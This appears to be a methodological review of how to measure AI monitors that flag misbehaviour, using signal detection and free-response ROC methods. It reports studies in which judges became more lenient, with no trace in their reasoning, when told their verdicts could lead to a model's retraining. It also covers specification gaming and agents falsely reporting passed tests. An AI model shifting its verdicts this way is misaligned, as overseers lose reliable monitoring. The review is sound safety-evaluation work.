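A developer who measures a model's false alarms with a yes/no prompt and then deploys it to mark passages may get more false alarms than expected. Gemini-2.5-Flash's false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. The effect differs between kinds of misbehaviour. With the evidence prompt, DeepSeek-V3's false-alarm rate rose from 47% to 69% for safety violations but fell from 21% to 15% for sycophancy and bias. A single c for the whole benchmark therefore averages thresholds that moved in opposite directions.

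Smaller changes in wording also affect how often a monitor flags. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, found that a terse prompt cut GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate from 58% to 21%. The models' ranking barely changed between prompts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a more lenient rubric flipped between 32% and 70.5% of four judges' verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. But a new rubric also changes what counts as unsafe, so d' computed after the change would mean little without new labels.

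### Telling the monitor what an error costs

Operators could also state their priorities and let the model adjust its threshold. *Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested whether models become more cautious about a particular answer when the prompt says that answer carries a high risk. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 classified single sentences as positive or negative, as spoken or written, and as intact or missing a "the". Spotting a missing word is a simple kind of error detection, but none of these tasks is monitoring. Each estimate used at least 10,000 sentences, enough to detect small changes in d'.

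GPT-5's c moved away from the risky answer in every task, by between 0.68 and 1.40. The other two models' c usually moved in that direction too, but by less than 0.5, and sometimes it hardly moved. When Mistral classified sentences as spoken or written, for example, a warning about one answer moved c by 0.44, while a warning about the other moved it by only 0.02.

Discriminability (d') did not differ significantly between risk conditions in 19 of 27 comparisons, and it differed clearly in four. Three of those four were GPT-5's, including a 41% difference on the missing-word task. The warning may not have changed what GPT-5 could detect. If the two kinds of sentence produce evidence with unequal spreads, d' changes whenever the threshold moves a long way, and GPT-5's threshold moved furthest on the missing-word task.

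How far a model's threshold shifts can also depend on how large the stated costs are. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) gave models emergency-triage cases and stated the cost of each kind of error. The cost ratios implied by the models' decisions rose and fell with the stated ratios.

The effect of telling a judge what its verdict will do to the model under review is less predictable. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) added one sentence about this to the prompts of three judges, saying for instance that low scores would lead to the model's retraining. On responses to harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, the share that DeepSeek-R1-32B flagged fell from 33.1% to 26.0% for subtly harmful responses and from 9.4% to 6.0% for safe ones. Its c therefore rose from 0.88 to 1.10, while d' stayed at about 0.9. For the other two judges, c rose by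 0.17 and 0.13, and d' changed by less than 0.1. With only 150 responses of each kind, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in d'.

Gupta and colleagues expected judges to be stricter if high scores meant release to millions of users, but most results again moved toward leniency. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1-32B's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 judgments, so an operator who reads the reasoning might not notice that the threshold has moved.

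### Earlier work in the monitor's context

A monitor's threshold can shift without any instruction to change it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, studied models that check mathematical solutions. Before the model checked a new solution, its context contained an exchange in which it audited a different solution and was then asked to repair it. The text of the new task was identical in every condition. The experiment used three models, five wordings of the instructions, 929 flawed solutions, and up to 929 correct ones.

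The earlier audit and repair lowered false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points, compared with an exchange of the same length about something else. Compared with no earlier exchange, c also moved away from flagging in all 15, and in 13 the change remained significant after correction for multiple tests. No change in d' was significant after correction. Ministral-3-14B's hit rate fell from 96.9% to 95.7% and its false-alarm rate from 69.1% to 62.6%, so c moved from −1.18 to −1.02 and d' only from 1.37 to 1.40. Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out that their test for d' was half as precise as their test for c, and that d' rose slightly in 13 of the 15 combinations, so a small real gain is possible. In a smaller check with written reasoning switched on, c still moved in two models and the estimated changes in d' were below 0.01.

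This is probably the clearest demonstration of a threshold shift in a task close to monitoring, because it had enough flawed and correct items and hit rates mostly around 90%. It also shows that a pipeline can change a monitor's threshold by accident. A developer who reuses one long conversation to check and repair many documents may get a more lenient monitor than the one they tested. The leniency helped here, since a manual check of 50 of Ministral's original false alarms found that 41 were wrong, but it would be harmful in a monitor that already misses too much.

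Merely telling the two Qwen models about a future repair had a different effect. All 13 statistically reliable changes in d' were decreases. Direct instructions to be lenient cut false alarms by 14 points in Ministral, 4 in Qwen3.6-27B and 2 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, though the last change was statistically uncertain. Demanding strictness raised false alarms in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 12 points. Two Gemma models responded to neither instruction, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri left them out of the main analysis. In one of them, the earlier audit slightly raised false alarms, so its effect doesn't go in the same direction in every model.

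### Comparing thresholds across benchmarks

All these comparisons hold the benchmark fixed. Values of c can't be compared between benchmarks, because c is measured from a midpoint that depends on the benchmark's items. Suppose a monitor's threshold lies one standard deviation above the mean for clean documents. On a benchmark with a d' of 2, the midpoint is in the same place and c is 0. On one with subtler flaws and a d' of 1, the midpoint is at 0.5 and c is 0.5. On one with blatant flaws and a d' of 3, the midpoint is at 1.5 and c is −0.5. The same threshold would therefore look biased against flagging on the second benchmark and toward flagging on the third.

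A common scale of evidence avoids this problem. Dong and colleagues built one in FLIPACT, a test of whether a model recognises when an action is worth taking. It tests decisions to act, not monitoring, but the method could carry over. Each question describes a physical state and a tool, and a rule computes how much closer to normal the tool would bring the state. If v is the state's distance from normal, with a sign for its direction, and m is the change the tool makes, the evidence for acting is

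ΔU = |v| − |v + m|.

A very dry room has v = −2. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings it to 0, so ΔU is 2 and the right answer is yes. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps brings it to −5, so ΔU is −3 and the right answer is no. Dong and colleagues plot how often a model says yes at each value of ΔU and fit an S-shaped curve. The curve's slope measures discriminability, and the criterion, τ, is the ΔU at which it crosses 50%. A positive τ means the model is reluctant to act.

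Researchers tested 44 open models on 1,880 questions. Of the 21 whose criterion they could measure well with reasoning switched off, 18 were reluctant to act. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, although they are the same size. Developers should therefore measure a monitor's threshold again when they update it to a new release of the same model.

Even on this scale, the criterion was not a general trait of the model. Across 18 models, τ had almost no correlation with c on When2Call, the tool-calling benchmark (r = −0.01). Some of the apparent reluctance to act came from a preference for the word "no". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question, so that "no" meant acting, four of 16 models had a strong bias toward "no" and a nearly neutral threshold on the evidence. Evaluators could check a monitor the same way by asking it both whether a document contains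 a problem and whether the document is sound.

### Steering and training

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations. Dong and colleagues used it to make models more likely to act, and on When2Call it lowered the stricter Mistral release's c from 0.39 to −0.13. The result is only weak evidence that steering preserves discriminability (d'), because they considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value. In a wider test, 11 of 16 models moved significantly toward acting, but only four passed both control tests, which checked whether the chosen direction mattered.

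Their distillation experiment is more convincing. They trained four models, each to imitate a steered copy of itself, so that the shift became part of the weights. Qwen3-8B's τ moved from +2.33 to −2.11, while its slope went from 0.47 to 0.55. No model's slope changed significantly, though a stricter test confirmed that it was practically unchanged in only two. On other benchmarks, c moved toward acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark, and AUC stayed within 0.02 of its original value wherever they could measure it. Training on correct answers instead made the slope steeper and brought τ close to zero.

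In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) steered models that check mathematical solutions step by step. Steering in the same direction for every solution caught more errors but rejected more correct work, or the reverse, as a threshold shift would. They then used a probe, which estimates from the model's activations whether a solution is correct, to choose the direction for each solution. This raised the F1 score, here the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and on flawed solutions. Discriminability may have improved, because the probe supplies extra evidence. But this F1 also rises when an overly strict or lenient threshold becomes more balanced. Better localization could also have contributed, because a flawed solution counts as caught only if the model names the right step.

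Training on labelled misbehaviour can raise discriminability on one kind of problem and mainly move the threshold on another. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of insecure code, which raised its d' on insecure code from 1.3 to 4.6. On specification gaming in code, its miss rate rose from 43% to 90%, which they interpret as a failure to generalise. But its false-alarm rate also fell from 47% to 1%, and c rose from −0.04 to 1.80, a much stricter threshold. By the standard formula, d' rose from 0.25 to 1.05. Unequal spreads could explain that rise, since with a z-ROC slope of 0.67, d_a would be 0.27 before training and 0.32 after. Training on question-answering examples of sycophancy and bias instead lowered the threshold on specification gaming, with a c of −0.92 and a d' of 0.22. The untrained model could barely recognise specification gaming, so resetting the threshold would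 not make any of these versions a good monitor for it.

### Which controls leave discriminability alone

| Control | Effect on the threshold | Effect on discriminability |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed account of the work | Toward flagging in three of five models | Unclear, because hits were at the ceiling |
| Labels on the evidence | Hard to separate from discriminability | Probably raises it |
| Request for quoted evidence | Toward flagging in all four monitors | Rose clearly in one |
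| Stated cost of an error | Usually away from the costly answer | Clear difference in 4 of 27 comparisons |
| Earlier audit and repair in context | Away from flagging in three models | No detectable change |
| Distillation from a steered copy | Toward acting in all four models | No significant change |
| Training on correct labels | Moves, sometimes a long way | Rises on the kind of task trained |

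Distillation and an earlier audit come closest to changing only the threshold, but the distillation result comes from decisions to act, and the audit's effect is a side effect that few operators would choose as a control. Stating how serious an error would be is more practical, though it needs testing on each model. Cacioli found that temperature also changes how well the evidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it is a poor choice.

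If a monitor gives usable ratings, an operator can keep the same model and prompt and change just the rating at which the system reports a mark. This moves only the threshold, because every document keeps its rating.

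## Deciding whether a mark has found a true span

When a monitor returns passages as well as ratings, an evaluator has to separate its correct marks from stray ones before scoring localization. Researchers who study hearing faced the same problem in 1961.

### The free-response task

*The FROC paradigm and visual search*, a chapter of an online textbook on imaging studies, traces the term "free response" to an experiment by Egan, Greenberg and Schulman. Listeners heard two minutes of noise containing several faint tones at random times, and pressed a key whenever they thought they heard one. They didn't know how many tones there would be or when they would come. The experimenters then had to divide the key presses into hits and false alarms. A press just after a tone was probably a response to it, but a press a few seconds later could be a slow response or a false alarm. The experimenters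 also couldn't count the times a listener had correctly not pressed the key, so they couldn't calculate an ordinary false-alarm rate.

In 1969, Miller introduced the free-response ROC (FROC) curve, a plot of performance on this task. In 1986, Chakraborty and colleagues brought the task close to clinical practice. Readers looked at chest images of a dummy with simulated lesions and wrote their marks and ratings on a clear overlay. A mark earned credit only if it was close enough to a lesion.

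Imaging researchers also use three designs that restrict the reader's answer. The table shows all four designs applied to the 40-message transcript from the first section, which has problems in messages 14 and 38.

| Design | What the monitor returns |
|---|---|
| One rating per case (ROC) | 8 for the whole transcript |
| One forced location per case (LROC) | 8 for the whole transcript, and message 14 as the most suspicious place |
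| Fixed regions (ROI) | A rating for each block of ten messages, such as 3, 8, 0 and 0 |
| Free response (FROC) | Message 9 with a rating of 3, and message 14 with a rating of 8 |

One rating per case ignores location, so a study needs more readers and cases to show that an expert who finds the lesions is better than a novice who suspects healthy tissue in the same images.

A forced location fixes this, but the reader must mark exactly one place in every case, including the clean ones. Tests in which a monitor must identify the step where a failed agent run went wrong are similar but contain no clean runs. Many transcripts don't fit this format. In TRAIL, a set of 143 annotated agent traces, 81% have more than one error span and the average trace has four, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*.

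Dividing a text into fixed regions lets a monitor flag several places and gives ordinary hit and false-alarm rates, because each region either contains a problem or doesn't. However, two problems in one region count as one, and a problem that crosses a border counts twice. The free-response task avoids these limitations, but it requires a rule for matching marks to true spans.

### From marks to counts

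The evaluator compares each mark with the true spans in the same document, merges duplicates, and counts the correct and stray marks that remain.

Detection algorithms often mark the same place more than once, which radiologists rarely do. Their designers usually merge overlapping marks into one and keep the highest rating, even when a lower-rated mark lies closer to the lesion. Suppose a monitor marks all of message 14 with a rating of 8 and the commented-out assertion inside it with a rating of 6. Merging leaves one correct mark with a rating of 8. If overlapping marks weren't merged, a monitor could raise its count of correct marks by marking the same place repeatedly.

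*Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) merges overlapping marks in this way before scoring models that look for translation errors. This can go wrong when the problems themselves overlap. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers marked errors in machine-written news, and could mark the same words more than once if the words had more than one problem. Merging by overlap would turn two correct marks into one. It is safer to merge correct marks only when they match the same true span.

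Another approach is one-to-one matching, which pairs each mark with at most one true span and each true span with at most one mark. *What Counts as a Mistake?* (2026), a test of systems that find mistakes in Quran recitation, uses it so that one broad mark over several mistakes gets credit for only one. But one-to-one matching counts the second mark on message 14 as a false positive. That seems too harsh, since the repeated mark adds almost no work for a human who has already opened the message. An evaluator can avoid this by merging duplicate marks before one-to-one matching, which still keeps broad marks from getting too much credit.

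### Matching rules for text

In imaging, how close a mark must be to a lesion to count as correct depends on the clinical purpose. For round lesions 10 mm across, the textbook suggests accepting any mark within 10 mm of the centre, the distance at which two circles of that size would touch. It warns against applying any such rule rigidly and advises researchers to ask an independent radiologist about doubtful marks. For AI monitors, a sensible test is whether someone who opens the marked passage would see the problem.

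When the unit is a step in an agent's run, the strictest rule requires the exact step, while a looser rule accepts any step within k of the labelled one. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, tested a tool for finding the decisive error in failed runs by teams of agents. On runs from hand-built systems, the tool identified the exact step in 22–29% of cases, depending on the underlying model, and came within five steps in 43–53%. They excluded runs of at most ten steps from this comparison because a wide window would inflate the score. In a ten-step run, a tool that always picked step 5 would be within five steps of the label every time.

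A coarser unit has the same effect as a wider window. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the agent responsible for a failure in 60% of the hand-built runs but the right step in only 7%.

A mark may overlap the true span only partly, so there is more than one rule for deciding whether it has found the span. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words that the mark and the true span share, divided by the number of words in at least one of them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the mark that lies in the true span and the fraction of the true span that the mark covers. Researchers often compute both from characters instead of words.

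| Mark | Exact match | Any overlap | IoU | F1 | Inside the true span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten words | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Four of the ten words | No | Yes | 0.40 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Ten words, five of them shared | No | Yes | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |
| One of the ten words | No | Yes | 0.10 | 0.18 | Yes |
| The whole document | No | Yes | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |

For a single mark and a single true span, F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). The two measures therefore rank marks in the same order, and a threshold of 0.50 on IoU is equivalent to 0.67 on F1.

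The last row shows the weakness of the "any overlap" rule. A monitor that marks the whole document can't miss, but its mark doesn't help a human know where to look. In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) lengthened the marks of four models that look for translation errors. Longer marks raised scores under "any overlap" and lowered them under the stricter rules. The choice of rule also changed the ranking of 13 systems. Going from exact match to "any overlap" moved XCOMET-XXL from eleventh to third and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fifth.

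If a mark must lie inside the true span, a monitor can instead game the score by making its marks very short. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, propose a score of this kind, Span Coverage F1, for cases where the labelled passage is wider than the error itself. They also report that one-character marks got a perfect score, even though they covered only 3% of the labelled text on average.

A threshold on IoU blocks both tricks, except when the true span fills much of the document. So does a two-sided rule, which requires the shared text to make up a minimum share of both the mark and the true span. *HiMATE* (2025) illustrates the two-sided rule with a true span of "go back to the lab" and a mark on "back to the lab tomorrow". The two passages share four of their five words, or 80% of each, so they match at a threshold of 50%. (The paper miscounts the words and gives 75% and 60%.)

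The best IoU threshold may be low. *JuICE* (2026), a test of models that look for cultural errors, compared IoU thresholds with a language model's judgement of whether two spans marked the same issue. A threshold of 0.2 matched that judgement best, with an F1 of about 0.8. But at 0.2, a mark can count as a match even when it is almost five times as long as the true span it contains.

Perrella and colleagues avoid a threshold by giving partial credit. They match marks to true spans one-to-one. Each mark then contributes to precision the share of its characters that lie in its matched span, and each true span contributes to recall the share of its characters that its matched mark covers. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, 2026) adopted a severity-weighted version as its main score for error detection. Partial credit suits a single summary score, but the free-response method has to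 count each mark as correct or stray, so it still needs a threshold.

Two common ways of computing F1 also hide stray marks. The first scores each document separately, using the characters that its marks cover. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) points out that any set of marks that touches no true span then gets 0, whether it covers one character or a long passage. On a clean document, one stray mark therefore lowers the score as much as ten. The second averages F1 over documents, which favours monitors that mark very little, because a clean document without marks gets 1. When Perrella and colleagues deleted marks at random, this average went up. Pooling the marks from all documents before computing F1 removed the effect.

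### Correcting for lucky matches

Some marks land on a true span by luck, and a looser matching rule makes this more likely. Suppose a monitor places a ten-word mark at random in the 200-word document, and the true span is also ten words long and lies near the middle. Of the 191 possible positions, one matches exactly (0.5%), seven have an IoU of at least 0.5 (4%), and 19 overlap the true span at all (10%). With a 50-word mark, the chance of some overlap is 39%.

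To correct for this, an evaluator can compare the localization score, L, with the score that luck would produce, L_chance:

skill = (L − L_chance) / (1 − L_chance).

Skill is 0 for a monitor that performs at chance, 1 for a perfect one, and negative for one that performs worse than chance.

Suppose a monitor names the exact step in 30% of flawed 20-step runs and comes within one step in 37%. If the true steps are spread evenly, random guessing would be exactly right 5% of the time and within one step 14.5% of the time. Skill is (0.30 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.26 under the exact rule and (0.37 − 0.145)/0.855 = 0.26 under the within-one-step rule. Because the two scores are equal, the seven extra points are no evidence that the monitor's near misses were better than luck.

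*The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports almost the same result for eight monitors that looked for the first false step in physics solutions. Its L_chance is the score each monitor would get if it flagged the same solutions but picked the step at random. When the monitors had no reference answer, accepting a mark within one step of the first false step raised L by 0.111 and L_chance by 0.136. Skill hardly changed, from 0.199 to 0.201.

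This skill score still depends on how readily a monitor flags. A monitor that flags half of the flawed 20-step runs and marks the right step in every run it flags has an L of 0.50, an L_chance of 0.025 and a skill of only 0.49.

Picking a random step is also too weak a baseline when true spans tend to occur in the same position. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* tested three rules that always name the first, middle or last step. On customer-service tasks where the agent usually gave up, naming the last step was right in 67% to 96% of failed runs. The paper therefore compares each method with the best of the three rules, choosing that rule on half of the runs and scoring it on the other half.

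In airline tasks attempted by Llama-3.1-70B, for example, a method that reads the model's internal activations found the labelled step in 31% of failures, compared with 67% for the last-step rule. The method's skill is (0.31 − 0.67)/0.33, or about −1.1. When the rule is right 96% of the time, the denominator is 0.04, so one percentage point of accuracy changes skill by 0.25. The paper therefore mainly reports the plain difference, L − L_chance.

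Chance correction can't detect a monitor that marks the relevant passage whether or not it contains an error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) gave 15 models pairs of clinical notes, with an error in only one note in each pair. On one data set, the evidence that models cited for a correctly flagged note overlapped the erroneous sentence 69% of the time, compared with 12.6% for random choice. But models often called both notes wrong, and in 38% of those pairs, on average, they pointed to the relevant sentence in both. To catch these false marks, a test must include documents without errors.

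### When annotators disagree

All of these rules assume that the true spans are right. *MisSpans* (2026) gives an example from fake news: "Vaccines cause serious long term side effects in children." One annotator marks "cause serious long term" and another marks "long term side effects". They object to the same claim, but their spans overlap on only two of the six marked words, so the IoU is 0.33. This counts as agreement at a threshold of 0.2 but as a miss at 0.5.

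Belikova and Rykov measured how much such differences matter, using 154 model outputs that several people had annotated. They treated each annotator in turn as a monitor and scored that person's marks against those of the other annotators. The reference was either the text a majority of the others marked or all the text any of them marked.

| Rule | Score against the majority | Score against all marked text |
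|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| IoU | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Character F1 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The same marks receive scores ranging from 0.07 to 0.75. Even a monitor as good as a human annotator would score well below 1 on this test. Annotators agree even less on translation errors. When Perrella and colleagues scored professional annotators against one another with partial credit, F1 was between 0.28 and 0.44.

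Agreement between annotators can also be inflated. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), pairs of native speakers marked phrases in which a model contradicted or affirmed a user. Their F1 was 0.77 in English and between 0.78 and 0.88 in four other languages. But the annotators in those four languages started from labels that a lead annotator had suggested, which probably made their answers more similar.

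Clear instructions can settle some disputes in advance. Dou and colleagues told their annotators to mark the smallest span that contained the problem, because researchers can widen a span later but can't narrow it. For agent runs, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) specifies in its prompt that if the agent repeats a flawed strategy, the critical step is the one that introduced it.

Other disputes are about which event was the mistake, and a looser matching rule won't resolve them. In the physics study, annotators agreed on the exact first false step in only 43% of comparisons. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the mistake in 40 agent runs under the annotators' rules. It chose the same step as GPT-5.5 in 19 runs, and the two were within three steps of each other in only 23.

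The study also estimated how the agent's chance of success changed during each run. Claude looked for the mistake in 30 failed runs, and only one of its labels fell inside the interval where the failure was decided. Fifteen came later, three came earlier, and in the other 11 runs Claude found no mistake. A human annotator also put most labels where the chance of success had already fallen or didn't change. Two annotators can therefore agree on a step that did not decide the outcome, and a monitor's mark on the decisive step would then count as stray.

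### Errors that have no location

If an agent never runs the tests it was told to run, no message contains the mistake. A monitor could mark the final report if the report claims that the tests passed, but if the report doesn't mention the tests, there is no span to mark.

Omissions like this can make up most of a data set. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to find the step after which the agent could no longer reach its goal, and only 66 runs had one. In the rest, the agent stopped while success was still possible, and by convention the label marks the point where it gave up. This is why always naming the last step scored so well. On the failures with a verified step, rules based on position did little better than chance.

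The convention also lowers the scores of monitors that haven't been told about it. Mistral-Small-24B found the labelled step in 41% of failures in one set of airline runs and 5% in another. When the prompt included the rule that an omission counts as an error at the point of giving up, the rates rose to 85% and 31%.

It is better to record omissions separately. WMT asks systems to report whether each segment has a major omission, a minor one or none, because the missing content has no location in the translation. An evaluator of monitors could do the same and score these reports with ordinary hit and false-alarm rates. Alternatively, the monitor could mark the instruction that the agent ignored, since the missing item appears there. *What Counts as a Mistake?* does something similar by comparing locations in the reference text as well as in the recitation.

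### Ten documents scored by hand

Suppose a monitor reads four flawed documents, F1 to F4, and six clean ones, C1 to C6. The evaluator has chosen a matching rule and merged duplicate marks. The table lists the rating of every remaining mark.

| Document | True spans | Ratings of correct marks | Ratings of stray marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2 | 9, 7 | 4 |
| F2 | 1 | 3 | None |
| F3 | 1 | None | 8 |
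| F4 | 1 | None | None |
| C1 | 0 | None | 6 |
| C2 | 0 | None | 5, 2 |
| C3 to C6 | 0 | None | None |

The monitor found three of the five true spans in the flawed documents: both spans in F1 and the one in F2. It missed the one in F3 and the one in F4. It also made five stray marks, one each in F1, F3 and C1 and two in C2.

If location didn't count, the monitor would have three hits among the four flawed documents, including F3, whose problem it missed.

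A bad matching rule would distort these counts. Suppose another monitor puts one mark over the whole of each document. Under "any overlap", it finds all five true spans and makes six stray marks, one for each clean document. It would appear to find more problems than the first monitor with only one more stray mark. One-to-one matching would reduce its correct marks to four, because its single mark on F1 could match only one of the two true spans there. If the rule required an IoU of at least 0.5 and every true span was shorter than half its document, the monitor would find none of the five, and all ten of its marks would be stray.

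## Free-response curves and their summary scores

The counts from the ten documents describe the monitor at its lowest threshold, where it reports all eight marks. Raising the threshold removes correct and stray marks in different proportions, so a full description needs the counts at every threshold.

### The FROC curve

Two fractions summarize the marks rated t or higher. The lesion localization fraction (LLF) is the number of correct marks divided by the number of true spans. The non-lesion localization fraction (NLF) is the number of stray marks divided by the number of documents, both flawed and clean. Despite its name, NLF is a mean per document and can exceed 1.

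The FROC curve plots LLF against NLF as the threshold falls. With five true spans and ten documents, each correct mark moves the curve up by 0.2 and each stray mark moves it right by 0.1.

| Threshold | Mark that this threshold adds | NLF | LLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Correct, F1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 8 | Stray, F3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 7 | Correct, F1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 6 | Stray, C1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | Stray, C2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
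| 4 | Stray, F1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Correct, F2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Stray, C2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The curve stops at (0.5, 0.6). An ROC curve has a fixed endpoint at (1, 1), because a monitor can at most flag every document. LLF also has a maximum of 1, but a document can hold any number of stray marks, so the FROC curve has no fixed right edge. An evaluator also can't extend it beyond the last point, because the labels show that the monitor missed two true spans but not how many more stray marks it would have made before finding them.

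The area under the FROC curve is a poor score because it grows with every stray mark. A perfect monitor marks all five true spans and nothing else, so its curve is a vertical line with an area of 0. The monitor in the example has an area of 0.20. If it added a stray mark rated 1 to each of the ten documents, the curve would extend to an NLF of 1.5 and the area would rise to 0.80.

The same problem occurs with real readers. In *Chapter 3 Empirical plots from FROC data*, Chakraborty calculates the FROC and ROC areas for 20 combinations of four readers and five imaging methods. The combination with the lowest FROC area, 0.10, had the fifth-highest ROC area, and across all 20 the two areas were almost unrelated (R² = 0.03). Chakraborty uses the ROC area as the gold standard, which is debatable for a test of localization because the ROC area ignores location. But the FROC area is unusable under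 any standard because it gives a perfect monitor a score of 0.

### Inferred ROC, AFROC and wAFROC

Three other curves avoid the problem by using the false-alarm rate as the horizontal axis. It can't exceed 1, because a clean document counts only once however many stray marks it has. The curves differ in their vertical axes:

- **Inferred ROC:** the hit rate, with correct and stray marks counting alike. This is the ROC curve from the first section.
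- **AFROC** (alternative FROC): LLF.
- **wAFROC** (weighted AFROC): a weighted LLF. Each true span has a weight, and the weights within a document add up to 1. The evaluator adds up the weights of the correctly marked spans in each flawed document and averages the totals over the flawed documents.

A straight line joins the last point of each curve to (1, 1). The area under each curve is then a probability. For the inferred ROC, it is the AUC from the first section, which compares a random flawed document with a random clean one. For the AFROC, a random true span takes the place of the flawed document. For the wAFROC, one picks a flawed document at random, then one of its true spans with probability proportional to the span's weight.

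To write this as formulas, let xⱼ be the highest rating on clean document j, hᵢ the highest rating on flawed document i, and yᵢₛ the rating of the correct mark on true span s in that document. A clean document without marks, a flawed document without marks and a missed true span all get a rating of minus infinity. The function ψ(x, y) is 1 if y is greater than x, 0.5 if they are equal and 0 if y is smaller. With C clean documents, D flawed documents and T true spans in total,

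inferred ROC area = Σᵢ Σⱼ ψ(xⱼ, hᵢ) / (C·D)

AFROC area = Σᵢ Σₛ Σⱼ ψ(xⱼ, yᵢₛ) / (C·T)

wAFROC area = Σᵢ Σₛ Σⱼ wᵢₛ ψ(xⱼ, yᵢₛ) / (C·D).

A missed true span ties with an unmarked clean document and scores half a point, but loses to a clean document with any mark.

In the example, two of the six clean documents have highest ratings of 6 and 5, and the other four have no marks. The correct marks in F1, rated 9 and 7, outrank all six clean documents. The correct mark in F2, rated 3, outranks only the four unmarked ones. The missed spans in F3 and F4 tie with those four, so each span earns two points. The table gives the points that each flawed document earns, with the two spans in F1 weighted equally.

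| Document | Inferred ROC | AFROC | wAFROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| F2 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| F3 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| F4 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Total | 18 of 24 | 20 of 30 | 14 of 24 |
| Area | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The whole gap between 0.75 and 0.58 comes from F3, where the monitor raised an alarm with a rating of 8 but flagged the wrong passage. The inferred ROC gives this alarm full credit, while the wAFROC and the AFROC both count the true span as missed. The AFROC also counts F1 twice because F1 has two true spans. The monitor happened to find both, which offsets half of the loss from F3.

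Chakraborty took double counting seriously after hearing from a researcher whose bone scans had anywhere from a few lesions to a hundred. Agent transcripts could vary in the same way if an agent repeats one bad habit in dozens of messages, and a single transcript might then dominate the AFROC area.

Weights can also express how serious each problem is. An evaluator might give the commented-out assertion in message 14 of the first section's transcript a weight of 0.8, and the false report in message 38 a weight of 0.2. This choice can change the score considerably. In a nine-case example, Chakraborty gives one missed lesion 90% of its case's weight and gets a wAFROC area of 0.74, where equal weights would give 0.81. *Chapter 34 Analyzing FROC data*, from the same textbook, recommends equal weights unless there are strong clinical reasons for others. An evaluator who wants severity weights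 should set them before seeing any monitor's marks.

### What the areas leave out

A monitor that never marks anything has a wAFROC area of 0.5, because every missed span ties with every clean document. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a monitor is guessing. A monitor that marks every clean document and finds no true spans scores 0. Chakraborty defends the 0.5 score with the example of an expert who makes no false marks on healthy patients but can't see some very faint lesions. Such an expert deserves some credit for the healthy patients, but a human overseer would learn nothing from a monitor that marks nothing.

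Real readers can score this low. In *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, Thorén, Johnsson and colleagues (2021) had five radiologists look for abnormalities outside the colon on CT scans taken with a standard or a very low radiation dose. For abnormalities that might need follow-up, the AFROC areas were 0.50 and 0.48, about what a reader who marked nothing would get. The radiologists found some of these abnormalities, but their false marks cancelled out the gain.

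Most of the area can also come from the final straight line, where the monitor has no actual operating points. In the ten-document example, the last observed point on the wAFROC curve has a false-alarm rate of 1/3 and a weighted LLF of 0.5. The area under the line from there to (1, 1) is (1 − 1/3)(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.50, out of a total of 0.58.

For this reason, the area still depends on the lowest rating at which the monitor reports a mark. If the monitor had reported only marks rated 7 or higher, its wAFROC area would have been 0.63 instead of 0.58. With a cut-off of 4, the area would have been 0.50. A developer could therefore improve the score by deleting low-rated marks, without making the monitor better at finding problems. A comparison is fair only if both monitors report every span they rate as at all suspicious.

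The AFROC and wAFROC areas also ignore stray marks on flawed documents. If the stray mark on F3 disappeared, the inferred ROC area would fall from 0.75 to 0.58, but the other two areas would stay the same. Ignoring these marks matters little for the total number of false alarms when nearly all documents are clean. However, a human who opens a flawed transcript with ten stray marks may give up before reaching the correct one. *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* describes lung-lesion detection software that averaged 0.775 stray marks per patient with lesions and 0.272 per patient without. It recommends reporting the first average alongside the area.

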